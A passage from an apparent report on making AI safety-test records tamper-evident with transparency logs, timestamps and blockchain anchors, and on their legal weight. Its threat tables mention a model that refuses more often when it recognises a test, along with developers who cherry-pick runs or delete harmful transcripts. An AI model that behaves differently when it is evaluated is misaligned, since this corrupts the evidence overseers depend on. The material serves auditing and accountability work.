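The developer could still enter 20 agents, since anyone can register a new address, and advertise only the most successful one after the results are in. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 forecasts to reliably detect an average advantage of 0.02 over the market. Under their assumptions, the standard error at that point is about 0.008. If 20 equally skilled agents made independent errors, the best would therefore appear about 0.015 better than it was, which is most of the advantage that the benchmark is designed to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's claim that the records can't be selectively reported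 holds only for a single agent's history.

The contract also can't verify which model produced a forecast, or whether a person did. The paper's results come from a simulation, with live results to follow, so they don't yet show how the participants behave in practice.

The outcome of a safety test is seldom outside the developer's control. In a refusal test, for example, the model produces the result within seconds on the developer's own machines, so the developer can see the score before deciding whether to anchor it. Actual harm after release would be an outcome outside the developer's control, but serious incidents are rare, may take years to come to light, and often become public only if the developer reports them.

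A developer could use part of the design by predicting the result of someone else's test. Before an auditor writes 1,000 new requests, the developer could anchor the hash of its model and a forecast that the model will refuse between 975 and 995 of them. The auditor would then run the test and publish the result whatever it was. The developer couldn't choose among results it had already seen, but readers would have to trust the auditor to keep the requests secret and grade the answers fairly.

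| What the verifier relies on | How it can fail in our example | Remedy | What the remedy still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete capture | The software repeats 55 requests and logs only the last answers | Fix the random numbers in advance, and record all traffic independently | Someone checks the answers, and no traffic takes another route |
| No selection | The developer reveals the best of 20 runs | Register the plan and number the runs | One official address, and no useful rehearsals |
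| The same model | The developer tests a cautious version and sells another | Version hashes, an attested test and escrow | Secure hardware, a reliable custodian and an independent judge of when to release |
| Available evidence | 40 harmful answers disappear | Count missing records as failures, and deposit a copy | The log states its length, and the custodian is independent |
| Control of keys | An employee anchors a false transcript, or the developer disowns a true one | Threshold signatures and prompt notice of theft | The people holding the key shares are independent |
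| Prompt anchoring | The developer edits the transcript overnight | A published schedule of anchors | Someone watches for gaps |
| A secure recorder | An intruder invents the last 350 records | A separate recorder and copies elsewhere | The intruder can't reach the recorder or falsify its inputs |
| A meaningful test | The model refuses more often when it recognises a test | Realistic requests chosen by an outsider | The model doesn't recognise them either |

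## Is a public blockchain needed, or would another kind of log do?

Most developers can anchor a safety test without a public blockchain, as long as someone outside the company holds the hash and everyone who checks it later sees the same one. A timestamping authority or a public log can do this if the verifiers trust whoever runs it. A blockchain is worth the extra trouble when the developer can't predict who will want to check the record, or when those people can't agree on who should hold it.

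Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five options:

| Option | Whom or what a verifier trusts | What the parties must agree on first | Who can check | What survives if the operator fails | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The developer | Nothing | The developer | Nothing | None |
| Signed digest | The signing key | Whose key counts | Anyone with the public key | Digests already delivered | Negligible |
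| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log | Anyone with the proof | Whatever others have copied | Low |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority | Anyone with its certificate | Whatever others have copied | Low |
| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running | Nothing | Anyone with the proof | The hash, but not the evidence | Medium |

The last column matters less than it did, since an anchor on Ethereum cost about a cent in late November 2026.

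### Signatures and timestamps

A signed digest is a hash that the developer signs and sends to someone. If our developer emails its signed Merkle root to a regulator on the evening of the test, the regulator can check any transcript against that root for years. A second regulator that did not receive the root has to rely on the first. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in customers' cloud accounts, protects its logs with a chain of digests. This chain works for a customer investigating its own staff, but not for a dispute involving Amazon.

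A signature doesn't show when someone signed. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) describes a draft format for signed records of whether a system allowed or blocked a request. Chueayen points out that the issuer chooses the date in each receipt. Someone who steals the issuer's key in 2028 can therefore sign receipts dated 2026, and the format offers no way to tell them from genuine ones. Chueayen leaves this problem to outside logs, witnesses or timestamping authorities.

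RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, defines a common format for the simpler of Haber and Stornetta's two timestamping services. The authority returns a signed token containing the developer's hash, the time and a serial number. As in the original scheme, a dishonest authority can sign a false date. The standard suggests getting tokens from two authorities in case someone steals one authority's key. This also makes bribery harder, because the developer would have to corrupt both authorities.

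RFC 3161 doesn't require a timestamping authority to publish a list of the timestamp tokens it issues, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer got tokens for 20 transcripts and revealed only the best one.

### How Certificate Transparency works

A transparency log does publish its entries. The best-known logs belong to Certificate Transparency, which deals with a weakness in how browsers recognise websites. A browser trusts a bank's website because a certificate authority, usually a company, has vouched for it. If the authority makes a mistake or suffers a break-in, it may issue a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal. The logs expose such certificates in four steps:

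1. The certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed promise to include it.
2. The operator adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and signs the new root.
3. Major browsers reject certificates that come without such promises.
4. The bank, or a monitoring service it uses, reads the new entries and looks for certificates the bank never requested.

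The operator must also show, with a consistency proof, that it hasn't changed or removed old entries. Suppose the log has four entries with root k and later grows to seven. The operator supplies l, the combined hash of entries five to seven. Anyone who kept k can compute H(0x01 || k || l) and compare the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

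Our developer could enter its name, the test number and the Merkle root of its transcripts in a similar log. Readers would see if test 12 was missing, and the developer would notice if a thief used its key. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a monitor that warns software developers of similar misuse.

Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones, but customers don't reject an AI model because some of its safety tests are missing from a log. Without that pressure, a log of safety tests would contain only what developers chose to enter.

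Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, was paying nearly a million dollars a year to run its logs. A newer design stores the log as static files instead of in a database, and Feisty Duck puts the cost of one such log at about $10,000 a year. At November's fees, $10,000 would have paid for about a million anchors on Ethereum. A log of AI tests would be far smaller than a log of the web's certificates, so its main expense would probably be staff.

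Operators also shut logs down. Let's Encrypt scheduled its older ones to close in February 2026. In June, in the forum thread *DigiCert*, Roos (2026) postponed the closure of one of that certificate authority's logs after a complaint that outsiders couldn't download the entries in time. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) describes a retired log that exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 GB per item, so its operators now share it as a torrent. Our developer should therefore store the inclusion proof and the signed root with its transcripts, so that an auditor can still check them after the log closes.

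### Two views of one log

A log's operator can equivocate too, by keeping one tree for regulators and another for customers. Each tree passes its own consistency proofs, so those proofs don't reveal that the other tree exists. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Independent witnesses reduce how much users must trust the log's operator. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log. When the operator publishes a new root, it sends the witness a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the new tree extends the old one. Users reject any root without enough witness signatures. A witness doesn't read the entries, so it would sign a root that covers a false transcript.

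Witnesses take few resources to run because they store only one root per log. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds a log, privacy protections and witnesses to a directory of encryption keys in fewer than 500 lines of code. Waiting for the witnesses' signatures takes less than a second, and users accept a root once two of the three witnesses have signed it.

An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting trees. If there are n witnesses, and one audience requires a signatures while the other requires b, then at least

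a + b − n

witnesses must have signed both trees. With two signatures out of three, that is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so an operator needs only one dishonest witness to maintain two views. Valsorda describes the protection as holding unless a quorum colludes, which is too generous for this rule. If both audiences required all three signatures, the operator would need to corrupt all three witnesses, but a single witness going offline would stop the log. Using more witnesses eases this conflict. With seven signatures out of nine, the operator would have to corrupt five witnesses, and the log could keep running with two offline.

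In 2026 few witnesses were ready for serious use. Google's team offered witnesses for development and staging (the last stage of testing before release), but in April it was still preparing one for production, according to Transparency.dev. In June, IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* listed a similar set, with a production witness under construction. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs". Google's team has also placed 15 purpose-built devices with custodians around the world, but Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* acknowledges that a single organisation is behind all of them. Sigsum, a project for logging signatures, is further along and has released a ready-made policy that uses production logs and witnesses.

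### Logs for software and AI

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, records signatures in a transparency log called Rekor. People often ask its founders why they didn't use a blockchain. The first reason Hinds and Torres-Arias give in *sigstore, blockchain vs transparency logs* is the need to obtain a chain's currency and pay its fees. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* adds that an attacker with a majority can subvert a chain's consensus, and that public blockchains often end up with a centralised entry point anyway.

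Rekor also shows how slowly a widely used log changes. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a cheaper version and promised built-in witnessing "soon". The new version runs in production, but Sigstore has kept the old one as the default for its public service because switching would break some users' software, and the move to quantum-resistant cryptography will cause breakage again. The new version no longer supplies timestamps, so its users also need a timestamping authority. Sigstore's target for the public service is 99.5% availability, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year.

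AI companies already use transparency logs to identify software. Apple said in 2024 that it would log measurements of all software for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its devices. An iPhone sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in the log, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that records signatures in Sigstore's newer log. These entries can show which software a company released, but not how a model performed on a safety test.

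*Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) makes the clearest argument for a central log in AI. It proposes a system for recording the licences that AI companies obtain for web content. Publishers and AI companies distrust each other, but both deal with a broker, which issues the licences and records each one in a Merkle tree. Baskaran and colleagues reject a blockchain because they expect a central ledger to offer "the same verifiability without consensus overhead" and to write entries as fast as an ordinary database.

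The speed advantage is plausible, because the broker doesn't have to wait for a network to agree. The paper sets targets, such as issuing a licence in under 50 milliseconds, but has no measurements yet. The claim of equal verifiability goes too far, because the broker holds both the ledger and the signing key, and the design has no witnesses. The broker could show a publisher one version of the ledger and an AI company another. Baskaran and colleagues themselves call the broker a trusted third party.

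A central operator can, however, check the data behind an entry, which a blockchain can't. By default, Aegon's broker downloads the licensed content for 5% of transactions and checks that its hash matches the one the publisher and the AI company reported. The operator of a log for safety tests could similarly ask to see a few transcripts from each entry, or refuse entries that don't state how many records they cover.

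### Parties who trust no one in common

Suppose one company's AI agent delegates a task to another company's agent, which then deletes a customer's database. The companies disagree about whether the first agent authorised the deletion. Neither accepts the other's log, and they never chose a neutral one because they didn't expect a dispute. If both agents' recorders had anchored their logs on a public chain, the companies and a court could check both records. Bindschaedler and colleagues regard this as the case that justifies a blockchain.

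Parties who already expect to need each other's records can exchange signed hashes directly, which is simpler than using a public blockchain. Two rival laboratories could do this every evening, much as both sides would get a copy of the hashes under the verification plans for rival states.

A log or timestamp does not strictly require prior agreement. A court in 2029 may accept a timestamp from a reputable authority even if the two sides never agreed to use it. But to reject that timestamp, a sceptic needs to believe only that one company lied or lost its key. To reject a three-year-old anchor on Ethereum, the sceptic would have to believe that a large part of the network conspired and that everyone with an older copy of the chain failed to notice.

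A log can gain this strength if its operator anchors its root to a public blockchain. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* proposes using Ethereum as a witness for Rekor. Anchoring a log's latest root every hour would take 8,760 transactions a year and cost about $84 at November's fees. Every entry would then have a commitment that the operator couldn't replace, and the people making the entries wouldn't need cryptocurrency.

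### What users of a chain must trust

No single party can change a public blockchain, but large groups can interfere with it. On Ethereum, participants who control more than a third of the locked ether can stop new blocks from becoming final, and those who control a majority of it could keep a particular anchor out. Neither group could make a different transcript match an anchored hash. Ethereum had 1,060,822 validators in August 2024, but that figure overstates the number of independent participants because one company can run thousands of validators.

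Many people read a blockchain through a website or a company's server instead of running their own copy. The operator could report a false hash, so two auditors could again see different records. An auditor should therefore query several unrelated services or run software that checks the chain itself.

Until an anchor on a layer-2 network reaches Ethereum, an auditor has to rely mostly on the company that runs the sequencer, much as an auditor of a log without witnesses has to rely on the log's operator.

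Chains also differ in reliability. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while some other chains have had several. During an outage, an agent can keep working while its recorder can't anchor anything, so the unprotected window grows.

All the options depend on hash functions, which may become insecure while the records are still needed. Researchers produced two files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. If SHA-256 failed in the same way, a developer could prepare two transcripts with the same hash, anchor that hash, and decide later which transcript to reveal. Records anchored before the failure would still be credible. In 1992, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta described a remedy in which the owner timestamps the record again, together with its old proof, using a stronger hash function before the old one fails.

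Signatures will probably need replacing before hashes do. Chueayen notes that a large quantum computer could forge the signatures on receipts, while SHA-256 would still reveal changes under known attacks. Logs and witnesses also rely on signatures, so they have the same weakness. IPng's witnesses already offer a quantum-resistant key. Sigstore had hard-coded one signature method and SHA-256 throughout most of its system, and Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes the work of making the signature method replaceable.

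### A ledger run by a council

Hedera, the ledger EQTY Lab uses for its attestations, lies between a witnessed log and an open chain. Anyone can send it a transaction and read the result, but it launched with a council of large companies running all the computers that order transactions. On Ethereum, anyone who locks up enough ether can run one of these computers. Hedera sets its fees in dollars, which makes them easier to budget for than Ethereum's.

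The council can also act together quickly. In March 2023, after attackers exploited a flaw in Hedera's smart-contract software, its staff cut off public access until council members approved a fix. That protected users' money, but nobody could anchor anything in the meantime.

Trusting Hedera means trusting a group of named organisations, as with a log that has many witnesses. This may suit a hospital or a bank, which can assess those organisations and knows whom to hold responsible. It is less suitable for disputes between AI developers, because Hedera's council has included Google and IBM, which both build AI models. One council member couldn't rewrite the ledger alone, but a rival might reasonably prefer a network that its competitors don't help run.

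### Choosing an option

The choice depends mainly on who will check the record:

- *The developer's own staff.* A hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough.
- *One known auditor or regulator.* The developer can send a signed digest on the day of the test, and the recipient should note when it arrived.
- *Several parties who accept an established authority.* Timestamps from two unrelated authorities will date the record.
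- *A public that wants to follow all of a developer's tests.* A transparency log is the best fit, with enough independent witnesses that the operator can't easily corrupt them.
- *Unknown verifiers, or rivals with no intermediary in common.* An open blockchain is justified, either directly or as a witness for a log.

Our developer wants to convince people it can't identify in advance, so it should enter each test in a log and have the log's roots anchored on Ethereum or Bitcoin. Until suitable witnesses and a log for AI tests exist, it can anchor its own roots and get a timestamp as well. We base these recommendations on how the options work, since Bindschaedler and colleagues left a head-to-head test to future work.

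## What weight does an anchored record carry with regulators, courts and auditors?

In the European Union, a court can't reject an anchored record just because it comes from a blockchain, but an anchor on Ethereum has no special legal status. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs and report incidents, but it doesn't require them to use hashes or ledgers. Data-protection law is an obstacle to anchoring records about identifiable people on a public blockchain.

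### Logs and incident reports

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the article doesn't prescribe a blockchain or any cryptographic protection against tampering. Article 12 alone would allow a company to keep its log in a file that its own staff can edit.

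Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and sooner in some severe cases. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Our developer's refusal test mostly falls outside these articles, because a language model isn't itself a high-risk system, although a product built on it may be. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and document the tests, but it doesn't mention hashes or ledgers either.

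Anchors could still help a regulator enforce a deadline. Suppose that on 3 March a provider's recorder anchors an alert about an incident, and the provider reports the incident 22 days later, on 25 March. The provider can't claim that the alert first appeared on 20 March. It could still argue that nobody read the alert until then, since the 15-day deadline runs from when it became aware of the incident.

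Two other EU laws require reports in stages. NIS2 covers cybersecurity at essential and important organisations, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of digital products, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Both require an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Brömme suggests that anchored records could show what evidence a company had at each stage. An investigator could then check whether the 72-hour notification left out something the company already knew. The company must still work out whether an incident is reportable and who must report it, so Brömme describes anchoring as a layer of evidence, not a means of compliance.

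### What a court presumes about a ledger

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, governs electronic signatures, timestamps and similar services. A 2024 revision added electronic ledgers and gave them two levels of legal effect:

- *Any electronic ledger.* A court may not refuse a record solely because it is electronic or because the ledger isn't "qualified". The court decides how much the record proves.
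- *A qualified electronic ledger.* The court presumes that the records are intact and in the right order.

Suppose a rival claims that our developer altered its transcripts after the test. If the developer anchored them on Ethereum, it has to persuade the court that the anchor is reliable, probably with an expert's help. If it used a qualified ledger, the rival has to show that the ledger failed. Either way, someone must still check that the transcripts match the recorded Merkle root. The presumption in favor of a qualified ledger doesn't cover whether the model really refused 985 requests.

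LSTI, a French certification body that sells the necessary audit, says in *Who is eIDAS Certification for Qualified Electronic Ledgers Aimed At?* that the presumption also covers the date and time. Article 45k of eIDAS mentions only order and integrity. A ledger could record tests 12 and 13 in the right order but give both the wrong date. eIDAS has a separate presumption for dates, which applies to qualified electronic timestamps. If the date is likely to matter in court, our developer should also get a qualified timestamp.

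### Why Ethereum doesn't qualify

Under Article 45l, one or more qualified trust service providers must create and manage a qualified ledger. Such a provider is a company that has passed an audit and answers to a national supervisor. Nobody manages Ethereum in this sense. LSTI calls it "extremely complex" to certify Bitcoin or Ethereum directly, because a legal entity must be liable for governance, security breaches and compensation. The wording of Article 45l supports the stronger conclusion that these networks can't qualify as they work today.

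The European Commission's *eIDAS* implementing regulation (2025) lists the standards for qualified ledgers. Users must sign their records with certificates that identify them, whereas an Ethereum address can belong to anyone. The provider must tell its supervisor about a significant planned change a month in advance, and about an unplanned one within 24 hours of learning of it. A provider that doesn't follow these standards may show by other means that it complies with eIDAS, according to the recitals reproduced in Europalov's *eIDAS-forordningen*. The ledger would still need a qualified provider.

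A ledger with restricted membership has a better chance of qualifying under eIDAS. ETSI's *Application of PDL to Amended Regulation 910/2014 (eIDAS 2) Qualified Trust Services* (2024), a report by a group at the European telecommunications standards body, finds that such ledgers already meet the requirement that any later change be detectable. But eIDAS regulates each provider separately, so a group that runs a ledger together would need further rules for admitting members and keeping their copies synchronised. ETSI also warns that such a ledger can't reliably show which of two events came first if both occur within the time its computers need to agree.

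A qualified ledger doesn't have to be a blockchain. The technical specification from CEN (2026), a European standards organisation, covers both centralised and distributed ledgers. Although a supervised company's own database would be easier for one party to corrupt than Ethereum, it could therefore carry more legal weight, because EU law relies on having a company to hold responsible and a public blockchain is meant to work without one. A qualified provider could record our developer's tests and regularly anchor the ledger's latest root on Ethereum. The legal presumption would come from the qualified ledger, and the anchor would let outsiders check the provider.

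The US state of Vermont treats public blockchains more generously. Under a 2016 law, section 1913 of title 12 of its statutes, a blockchain record can be self-authenticating if a qualified person swears to when it entered the chain and how it was kept. The court then presumes that the record is authentic, that the recorded date of entry is correct, and that the person identified on the chain made the entry. The other side can produce evidence against each point. The presumption expressly excludes the truth of the contents. Because our developer puts only a hash on the chain, a court would also have to decide whether the presumption covers the transcripts behind the hash.

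### When a hash is personal data

Data-protection law is hardly a concern if our developer writes all its test requests itself and mentions no real people. But realistic tests may draw on customers' conversations, and an agent's log may name the people who approved its actions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their data erased in many circumstances, but nobody can remove a Merkle root from Ethereum.

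The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, adopted its final guidance on this conflict on 7 July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) treat both encrypted personal data and hashes of personal data as personal data. The EDPB also says that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance".

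Supporters of blockchains often reply that a company can destroy the decryption keys instead. How well this works depends on what the company put on the chain:

| On the chain | What the company deletes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data | The decryption key | Unreadable data, until someone breaks the encryption or finds a leaked key |
| A hash made with a secret key or a long random string | The data, and the key or string | A hash that nobody should be able to link to the data, if the key or string never leaked and the hash function is still secure |
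| A perfectly hiding commitment | The data and the random value used to make it | A value from which nobody can recover or recognise the data |

Destroying the key is a weak answer when the encrypted data itself is on the chain, because anyone can keep a copy and wait for better codebreaking methods. It is more convincing when only a commitment is on the chain. The EDPB considers a hash made without a secret key or random string generally insufficient on a public blockchain.

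The strongest privacy option has a cost for auditors. In a Pedersen commitment, a common perfectly hiding scheme, the developer turns its data m and a random number r into

C = gᵐ × hʳ,

where g and h are public values in a suitable mathematical group. For any other data there is also some r that gives the same C, which is why C reveals nothing. Finding that second r is infeasible today, but a large quantum computer could do it. The developer could then pass off a new transcript as the one it had committed to years earlier, and the anchor wouldn't expose the swap. For records that must remain credible for decades, a hash with a long random string is the safer choice.

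Suppose a customer asks our developer to erase the conversation behind transcript 417. The developer deletes the transcript and its random string, and has auditors and custodians delete their copies. It keeps the transcript's hash, because the inclusion proof for transcript 418 needs it.

In the Flight Recorder, destroying an event's key doesn't make its payload permanently unreadable, because the batch key can recreate that key. By Bindschaedler and colleagues' formula, the master secret can recreate the batch key in turn, so destroying the batch key alone isn't enough either. Deleting the encrypted payload is simpler, and possible because it is stored off-chain, but copies held by others would remain. The event record may also still identify someone by the time and the tool used. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their method satisfies the GDPR.

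Erasure can also interfere with an audit. If the auditor counts missing transcripts as harmful answers, complying with the law lowers the developer's score. Otherwise, the developer could remove harmful transcripts and claim that customers had requested their erasure. An independent auditor could grade a transcript before it is deleted and sign the verdict. A better option is for the developer to replace the customer's details with invented ones before the test.

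The EDPB is not entirely consistent about hashes. In one passage it accepts a keyed hash as a proof of existence where a company needs to put personal data on a chain, but in another it advises against recording hashed personal data there at all. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) declined to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. Despite objections, it also kept its preference for blockchains with restricted membership because they make it easier to assign responsibility.

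The guidelines allow a public blockchain only if public access is necessary for at least one purpose of the processing. Our developer could argue that public access is necessary because it wants strangers to be able to check its claim, but it should write down why a restricted ledger wouldn't do. It should also send anchors from a company address, because an address that identifies an employee can be personal data.

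### What an auditor can check

| The auditor's question | With the developer's logs alone | With anchored records | What still needs access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the transcript since the anchor? | Relies on the developer | Can compare it with the chain | The transcript |
| Did a human approve the agent's action first? | Reads an entry that someone could have added later | Can check whether the approval was on the chain before the action | The approver, and the system that enforces the rule |
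| Did the model give these answers? | Can re-run answers, but can't exclude later edits to the rest | Can re-run a random sample of a fixed set | The weights, unless the developer supplies a proof |
| Did the developer leave out any runs? | Can't tell | Can spot gaps in a registered plan | Staff and computing records |
| Does the model refuse harmful requests outside the test? | Can't tell | Can't tell | The model, with new and realistic requests |

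The second row is typical of compliance work. Brömme lists similar questions, such as whether an agent's action matched the one a human approved, or whether someone recorded an exception before bypassing a control. If an approval is recorded only as a name in a text field, whoever controls the software could have typed it, so Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver sign the specific action.

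Brömme also proposes that a monitoring program regularly compare stored records with their anchors, check their sequence and anchor a report of its findings. A regulator could then see whether a company had checked its records every night or only in the week before the audit. But Brömme acknowledges that a company can faithfully document a badly designed control.

An auditor can't tell from the records alone whether 985 refusals is a good result. They would need to read the requests, try new ones and ask the developer's staff how they chose the test. FAR.AI's summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* describes outside evaluators as often short of resources and limited in what they can see of how developers build their models. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology, discussed confidential audits like those that Schnabl and colleagues designed.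 Such audits would give an evaluator deeper access to the model, but the evaluator would still need to talk to staff.

### Evaluators inside the company

Two American proposals, neither of which is law, would place evaluators inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would use government evaluators, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for evaluators inside the laboratories.

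A resident evaluator could discover things no anchor reveals. With access to the servers, they could find the 55 first answers that the test software left out of its log. They could also ask an engineer why the company ran the test 20 times, or test the model on requests the developer had never seen.

The public would receive the evaluator's findings but not necessarily the evidence. People would have to trust that the company hadn't misled the evaluator and that the government hadn't softened the report. Anchoring would help with part of this problem. If evaluators anchored a hash of their notes and transcripts each evening, neither the company nor a later government could alter those records unnoticed. This would cost about a cent a day, and evaluators could do it even if the company refused to anchor anything.

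### Who anchors evaluation evidence?

Public examples from the leading AI developers are hard to find. Neither Brömme nor Bindschaedler and colleagues name a frontier developer or a government AI safety institute that anchors its evaluation evidence on a public blockchain. FAR.AI's account of the May 2026 workshop covers trusted hardware, zero-knowledge proofs, re-running, physical sensors and formal verification, but doesn't mention blockchains. A developer may be anchoring evidence without announcing it, but outsiders couldn't use the anchor until the developer told them about it.

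The closest commercial examples are Apple's public log of the software on its AI servers and EQTY Lab's use of Hedera to anchor hardware attestations. Anthropic has invested in proofs instead. It publicly committed to a prototype that would tie a model's answers to particular weights, and later released FlashProve. FAR.AI notes that developers have their own reasons to want such proofs, which can help them detect tampering by insiders. Developers have less reason to anchor their safety test results, because anchoring would make unfavourable results harder to revise and the AI Act doesn't require it.
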